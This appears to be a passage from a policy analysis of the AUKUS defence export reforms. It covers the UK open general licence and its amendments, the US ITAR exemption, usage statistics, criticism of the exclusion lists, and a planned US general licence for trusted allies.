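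More sensitive material also needs an approved transport plan. To send classified files electronically, a company must use suitable encryption and hold any necessary government clearance.

American and Australian organisations that use the licence while working in Britain do not need further F680 approvals. The Export Control Joint Unit expects the British contractor that shared the technology with them to have obtained any necessary approval already.

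### Declarations, records and audits

For a physical shipment, the commercial documents must state that the items are travelling under the UK licence or give the exporter's licence reference. The exporter must also enter the reference in the government's export system. An emailed drawing needs no such declaration, but the exporter must record the transfer.

Exporters must keep their records for at least four years after the end of the calendar year in which the export took place. The records must include any letters of clearance from the Ministry of Defence and the evidence of the recipient's status. Users of British open licences must also report each year on how they have used them.

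ECJU visits companies to audit them, and they must complete a questionnaire beforehand. If the auditors find failings, the Department for Business and Trade can send a warning letter with a deadline. A company that misses the deadline may lose the use of the licence until it complies, though it can apply for individual licences in the meantime. Breaches of export controls can also lead to prosecution and up to ten years in prison. For unclassified items, officials mostly check the exporter before it registers and after it has exported, and leave the decision on each shipment to the company.

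### What the licence adds to older ones

British exporters already had several narrower open licences for military trade with Australia or the United States. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Export Licence (Exports in Support of Joint Strike Fighter)* (2024) covers only the F-35 fighter programme. Another licence covers technology for military goods, and a third applies to exports under the 2007 defence trade treaty with the United States. The AUKUS licence covers the entire Military List except the items in the exclusion table, so partners can use it for a new project without waiting for the government to write a separate licence.

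The AUKUS licence adds much less for dual-use items. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), which took effect on 25 June 2026, covers Australia, the United States and many other countries. It is slightly broader than Schedule 1 of the AUKUS licence and does not require either side to be an authorised user.

| | UK licence | Dual-use licence of June 2026 |
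|---|---|---|
| Military List items | Most | None |
| Dual-use items | Annex I, except Annex IIg and three further entries | Annex I, except Annex IIg and one further entry (for Australia and the US) |
| Vetting as an authorised user | Required | Not required |
| Parts for products bound for other countries | Not permitted | Permitted if a company in a covered country does some work on them first |

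A quantum computing company that makes no military products therefore has little reason to become an authorised user just to export from Britain. It must still look into suspicious end uses, because the June licence does not cover items for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes.

This was also largely true before June 2026. The new licence merged two older ones that already covered Australia and the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual use items*. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* reports that ECJU expects the reform to save more than 500 individual applications a year. Most of that saving presumably comes from newly added destinations such as South Korea and Singapore, so it is not evidence of what AUKUS has achieved.

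### Three amendments

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) has amended the licence three times since it took effect in September 2024. According to O'Connor (2025), in *NTE 2025/07*, the first amendment, on 20 March 2025, brought the exclusions closer to the American list and explained US terms more precisely. The October 2025 text defines terms such as "manufacturing know-how" and "design methodology". ECJU says it uses American terms to align the lists and to avoid controlling more than necessary. An exclusion for manufacturing know-how, for instance, still lets a company share more general information about the same product.

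The second amendment, on 2 October 2025, continued the alignment. It excluded more nerve agents, along with prototypes, test models and maintenance equipment for naval nuclear propulsion (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2025/26*, 2025). It also clarified the rules on F680 approvals and updated the wording on authorised users.

The third amendment, on 8 April 2026, expanded the licence to permit exports to the armed forces of Australia, the United States and the UK, including when they are deployed. Until then, its only destinations were those three countries, so a British company could not use it to send a spare part to an American unit in Estonia. Older open licences already existed for supplying British forces abroad, so the change probably matters most for American and Australian units.

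The Export Control Joint Unit describes the change as covering exports to the forces in general, so it appears broader than the American exemption for on-site support. The UK licence may therefore allow a British company to send a part to a deployed unit, but the company would still need American permission if the part contains US technology.

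## How much has changed in practice

When the U.S. Department of State finalised the exemption in December 2025, it reported that more than 700 organisations in Australia and the UK had become authorised users. It also reported that the excluded technology list would have ruled out the exemption for about 18% of the licence requests that officials checked over a three-month period, and that it had processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. These figures do not measure how much trade has used the exemption.

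### What the American figures measure

The figure of 700 counts the authorised users enrolled, any of whom may have received hundreds of drawings under the exemption or none. The department did not say how many were Australian and how many British, and described their activity only in general terms.

The 18% figure is based on the number of requests, so an application for a spare part counts as much as one for a missile. It also accounts only for the excluded list. A request for items not on that list could still fall outside the exemption because the recipient had not enrolled or the shipment was too valuable.

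The department did not give the dates of the three months, which affects what the 18% means. Before September 2024, almost all of this trade needed a licence, so the requests would have been a fair sample of the trade. After that date, exporters who used the exemption stopped filing requests, so excluded items would make up a larger share of requests than of trade. The later period is more likely, because the department says it expedited the barred requests, and it began expediting all export applications for the two countries on 1 September 2024.

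If the sample does come from the later period, each of the other 82% of requests either failed another condition or came from an exporter who could have used the exemption but applied for a licence anyway. The department has not published a breakdown, but the Australian and US defence departments evidently think the second group is large enough to matter. Their joint factsheet, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026), urges companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". Senior officials had exchanged letters to the same effect on 18 February 2026, though these did not change the law.

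The average of 16.6 days is well inside the statutory targets of 30 and 45 days. Before the reform, licences for Australia had taken up to 18 months, according to The Star's *Australia, Britain, US drop defence trade barriers to propel AUKUS* (2024), but comparing the two figures overstates the improvement because it sets an average against the worst cases. The average also excludes the work a company does before it applies, which often takes longer than the department's own review, according to Robertson's *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (2024).

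### Evidence of use

The only direct figure on use comes from Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025) reports that by 10 February 2025, less than six months after the reform began, more than 210 Australian companies had gained access to the arrangement and it had facilitated over A$25 million in licence-free exports to the UK and the United States.

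That is a modest sum. The government had set aside A$28 million in its 2024–25 budget to implement the reforms. But the figure covers only the first few months, and it may miss much of what Pillar II needs, since emailing a design to a research partner may not involve a sale. It also does not show how much of the trade was new, because companies would presumably have made many of the same exports with permits.

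Australia could publish better figures. Exporters must enrol as authorised users and notify the department through an online portal before each licence-free export, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Licence free environment*. Licence-free trade therefore still involves paperwork, and the government has a record of it but does not appear to have updated the February 2025 figure.

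Australia's permit statistics offer indirect evidence, because they count the exports that still need permission. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary report* (2025) shows that North America's share of the destinations on Australian permits fell from 27% in July–September 2024 to 11% in the next quarter. This timing is consistent with an effect of the reform, which began on 1 September. The department's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) gives an average share of 14% for 2025–26, half the share in 2023–24.

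| Australian export permits | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| To the United States, military items | 272 | 213 |
| To the United States, dual-use items | 109 | 48 |
| To the UK, military items | 103 | 120 |
| To the UK, dual-use items | 28 | 28 |
| All permits issued, any destination | 2,560 | 2,761 |

Permits for the United States fell while the total rose, which suggests the reform has removed some licensing. Permits for the UK did not fall, possibly because a permit naming several countries counts once for each, and an exporter may list the UK on a permit it needs for Germany anyway. The table understates the change because the first two months of 2024–25 came before the reform.

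But the American numbers have not kept falling. North America's share rose to 20% in April–June 2026, when Australia issued 17 dual-use permits for the United States, up from fewer than five in the same quarter a year earlier. The department's total workload has also shrunk by much less than the third it once forecast, from 4,283 applications in 2024–25 to 3,925 in 2025–26. Australia's new offences, which began in March 2025, may have generated applications that offset some of the reduction.

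There is less to go on for the other two countries. In December 2025, sixteen months after its exemption began, the U.S. Department of State still wrote that it "expects" far fewer licence applications and gave no count of how many it had received. British companies must report each year on their use of open licences. Even so, several basic figures do not appear to be public:

- the number and value of transfers under the US exemption;
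- the number of companies registered for the UK licence, and what they have exported under it;
- the share of authorised users that have made or received a transfer;
- the number of violations that authorised users have disclosed.

There also appears to be no independent audit of the reforms or representative survey of the companies they were meant to help.

### Whether the exclusions are too broad

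Australia's ministers describe the reforms as "generational" and say they are revolutionising trade with the two partners. The United States had been issuing about 3,800 defence export licences a year for Australia, and 70% of American exports to Australia under ITAR were forecast to become licence-free, as The Star reported. If the same share applies to the number of licences, about 2,700 fewer would be needed each year. The State Department could test the forecast by publishing the current number of licences.

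Critics in Congress focused on the items still excluded from the exemption. On 1 October 2024, a month after the exemption began, Mike Rogers and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairs of the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, asked the White House to remove as many items as possible from the excluded list. The administration said 80% of American defence exports to the two countries could now go without a licence. A Republican committee staffer told Robertson that the excluded share was 20% by value but 30% by number of licences, and that the list still held some of the technology most important to AUKUS. Before the law took effect, Jeffrey Bialos, a former Pentagon official, had raised a similar concern in *Is the FY24 NDAA a missed opportunity for AUKUS technology sharing?* (2023), which called for "usable" exemptions with greater technology sharing.

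The State Department did not change the list of exclusions between the staffer's estimate of 30% and its own later estimate of 18%, so the lower figure does not show that the exclusions have narrowed. If anything, the share of requests for excluded items should have risen once exempt trade dropped out of the sample. The 30% may have included items that failed other conditions, or many exporters may have kept applying for licences they no longer needed, which would fit the complaint in the factsheet.

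The disagreement is largely about what a licence review achieves. According to Robertson, the State Department eventually approves almost all British and Australian requests. Critics can reasonably conclude that the reviews take time and stop very little. The department still maintains that it must see transfers of critical technology before they happen. A high approval rate does not refute this, because officials can attach conditions to a licence and companies may not apply for licences they expect the department to refuse.

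Faster processing weakens the critics' case somewhat, since a wait of 16.6 days is easier to plan around than one of several months. But a joint project that needs a series of approvals as its design changes still faces repeated waits. The overall percentage is also a poor guide to the effect on Pillar II, because an exclusion that affects few licences can still hold up a whole undersea or hypersonic project if it covers the central technology. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, conceded in September 2024 that there was "more work to be done".

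### What companies report

Companies have complained mostly about the work of joining the arrangement and complying with it. In comments on the American rule, one commenter reported that British firms were still unsure how to enrol, which was causing delays. The U.S. Department of State replied that the UK Ministry of Defence had since issued more guidance. Another commenter could not find a list of American authorised users, because no separate enrolment exists for American companies. A third warned that new users would need training in export compliance generally, as well as in the exemption.

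The department has fixed some of these problems. For example, British users no longer face a separate rule on reporting changes to their corporate details. The three excluded lists still differ, however, so a company working in all three countries may have to check one item against more than one list.

Suppliers outside the scheme are harder to deal with. When a commenter asked how to share technology with them, the department pointed to ordinary licences and other exemptions. A small firm that makes a few military parts a year may decide that enrolling is not worth the trouble, so a prime contractor may have to run one system for enrolled suppliers and another for the rest on the same project.

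Some obstacles lie outside export licensing. One commenter told the department that AUKUS would succeed only if the United States also changed Foreign Military Sales, its system for selling arms to other governments. The department said that was outside the scope of the rule. The issue matters a good deal for Australia because it uses the system heavily.

British MPs heard about similar obstacles in September 2025, a year into the reforms. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 9 September 2025 · HC 841* (2025), a summary of the session, reports that the inquiry was told ITAR restrictions remained a barrier, alongside visas and security clearances. An exporter with every permission it needs can still wait months for an engineer's clearance. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that three industry bodies, ADS, techUK and Make UK Defence, gave evidence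 the following month. MPs asked about the excluded list, the authorised user community, inconsistent classification rules and the case for an AUKUS visa, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence · 21 October 2025 · HC 841* (2025).

### The risk of leakage

Other critics think the exemption goes too far. Two commenters opposed it outright, and another asked the U.S. Department of State to exclude more anti-tamper technology. The existing exclusion did not cover some protective technology that the Pentagon had validated but that was not part of an official US programme. The department consulted the Pentagon and declined the request.

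The worry behind such requests is that nobody can recall a design once someone has copied it. Governments rely on vetting and record-keeping to deter careless or dishonest users.

There is little evidence to show who is right. There has been no known scandal, but without figures on disclosed violations, this could mean that the safeguards work, that use is still low or that breaches have not come to light. The lack of data makes both the benefits and the drawbacks of the reform hard to measure.

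### From licences to equipment

Pillar II is meant to give the three armed forces new equipment, but it has delivered little. MPs on the UK Defence Committee argued that industry had no clear signal of what governments wanted to buy and that the government could not point to any capability fielded at scale, as UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports. Witnesses defended Pillar II as a long-term effort in emerging technology, but they did not persuade the committee. Its April 2026 report described progress on Pillar II as stalled, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). The report also criticised British political leadership, and Scott (2026), in *UK defence committee warns on AUKUS commitment, calls for renewed impetus*, quotes its warning of a "political drift" that could derail AUKUS.

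The partners have since made one firm commitment, a first "signature project" to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Shephard's *Five years on* reports that the project has funding and that the three countries expect their national systems from 2027. By October 2026, they had not said publicly what would follow it.

The project could become a useful test of the export reforms because the exemption probably covers only part of it. Partners should be able to share many unclassified components, but some of the acoustic and stealth technology is on the excluded list. The State Department also narrowed its controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles from 19 October 2026. Items that leave the Munitions List usually pass to the Commerce Department, whose rules for Australia and the UK are lighter.

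Even if the equipment arrives on time, it will be hard to say how much the reforms contributed. Money, a clear military requirement and a government willing to buy may all matter more than a licence. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief for the Australian research institute ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments are not enough to get equipment to military users. Barros wants the partners to start from a shared operational problem, check whether existing equipment or different tactics could solve it, and direct new research at any remaining gap.

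The brief proposes judging Pillar II by how well equipment performs against agreed requirements and how long it takes to get from agreeing on a need to first putting equipment into service. Export reform can shorten that time by removing some delays in the middle of the process, but it cannot help if the partners have not agreed on a need or if no one places an order.

### The planned general licence

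Other allies may soon get part of what Australia and the UK have. In November 2026 the State Department announced an overhaul of ITAR that would include a general licence, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). The licence would cover specified items going to the governments of the most trusted US allies. Brunnstrom reports that on 3 December Fleet White said he hoped to proceed with it "in the next month or so" and named South Korea as a possible beneficiary.

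The overhaul is easy to confuse with changes that already apply:

| Change | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US exemption and UK licence | In force since September 2024 |
| US exemption for on-site support to armed forces | In force since December 2025 |
| Narrower US controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles | In force since October 2026 |
| Shorter Munitions List and new licence exemptions | Proposed; comments closed on 30 November 2026 |
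| Cut in the licence review period from 60 to 50 days | Proposed |
| General licence for trusted allies | Planned; not yet in force |

PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* summarises a proposal to shorten the Munitions List and focus it on the most sensitive items. Exporters would then need fewer ITAR licences, whichever ally they sold to.

White said the AUKUS exemption had "started with something that is akin to" the general licence. He was probably referring to the State Department's pilot of open general licences, which PolicyRisk (2026) describes as allowing certain lower-risk transfers between named parties without individual review. South Korea might therefore be at an early stage of the route Australia and the UK have already taken.

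A general licence like this would reduce the AUKUS partners' advantage but not end it. White spoke of lower-risk items and did not mention technical help, whereas the exemption covers both technical help and classified technology. The advantage would shrink most for routine parts. For example, an American shipbuilder choosing between an Australian and a South Korean supplier of simple components might no longer find the Australian one easier to deal with.

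White said the United States and South Korea were working to link their export control systems, so it is too early to say whether South Korea's terms will be easier than Australia's. If other countries can get some of the same benefits on easier terms, the Australian government might fairly ask what it gained by rewriting its export laws.

Australian and British companies could also benefit from the new licence. If it covers re-exports and Japan is among the trusted partners, the British radio maker in the earlier example could sell to the Japanese government without waiting for the State Department to approve that particular sale.
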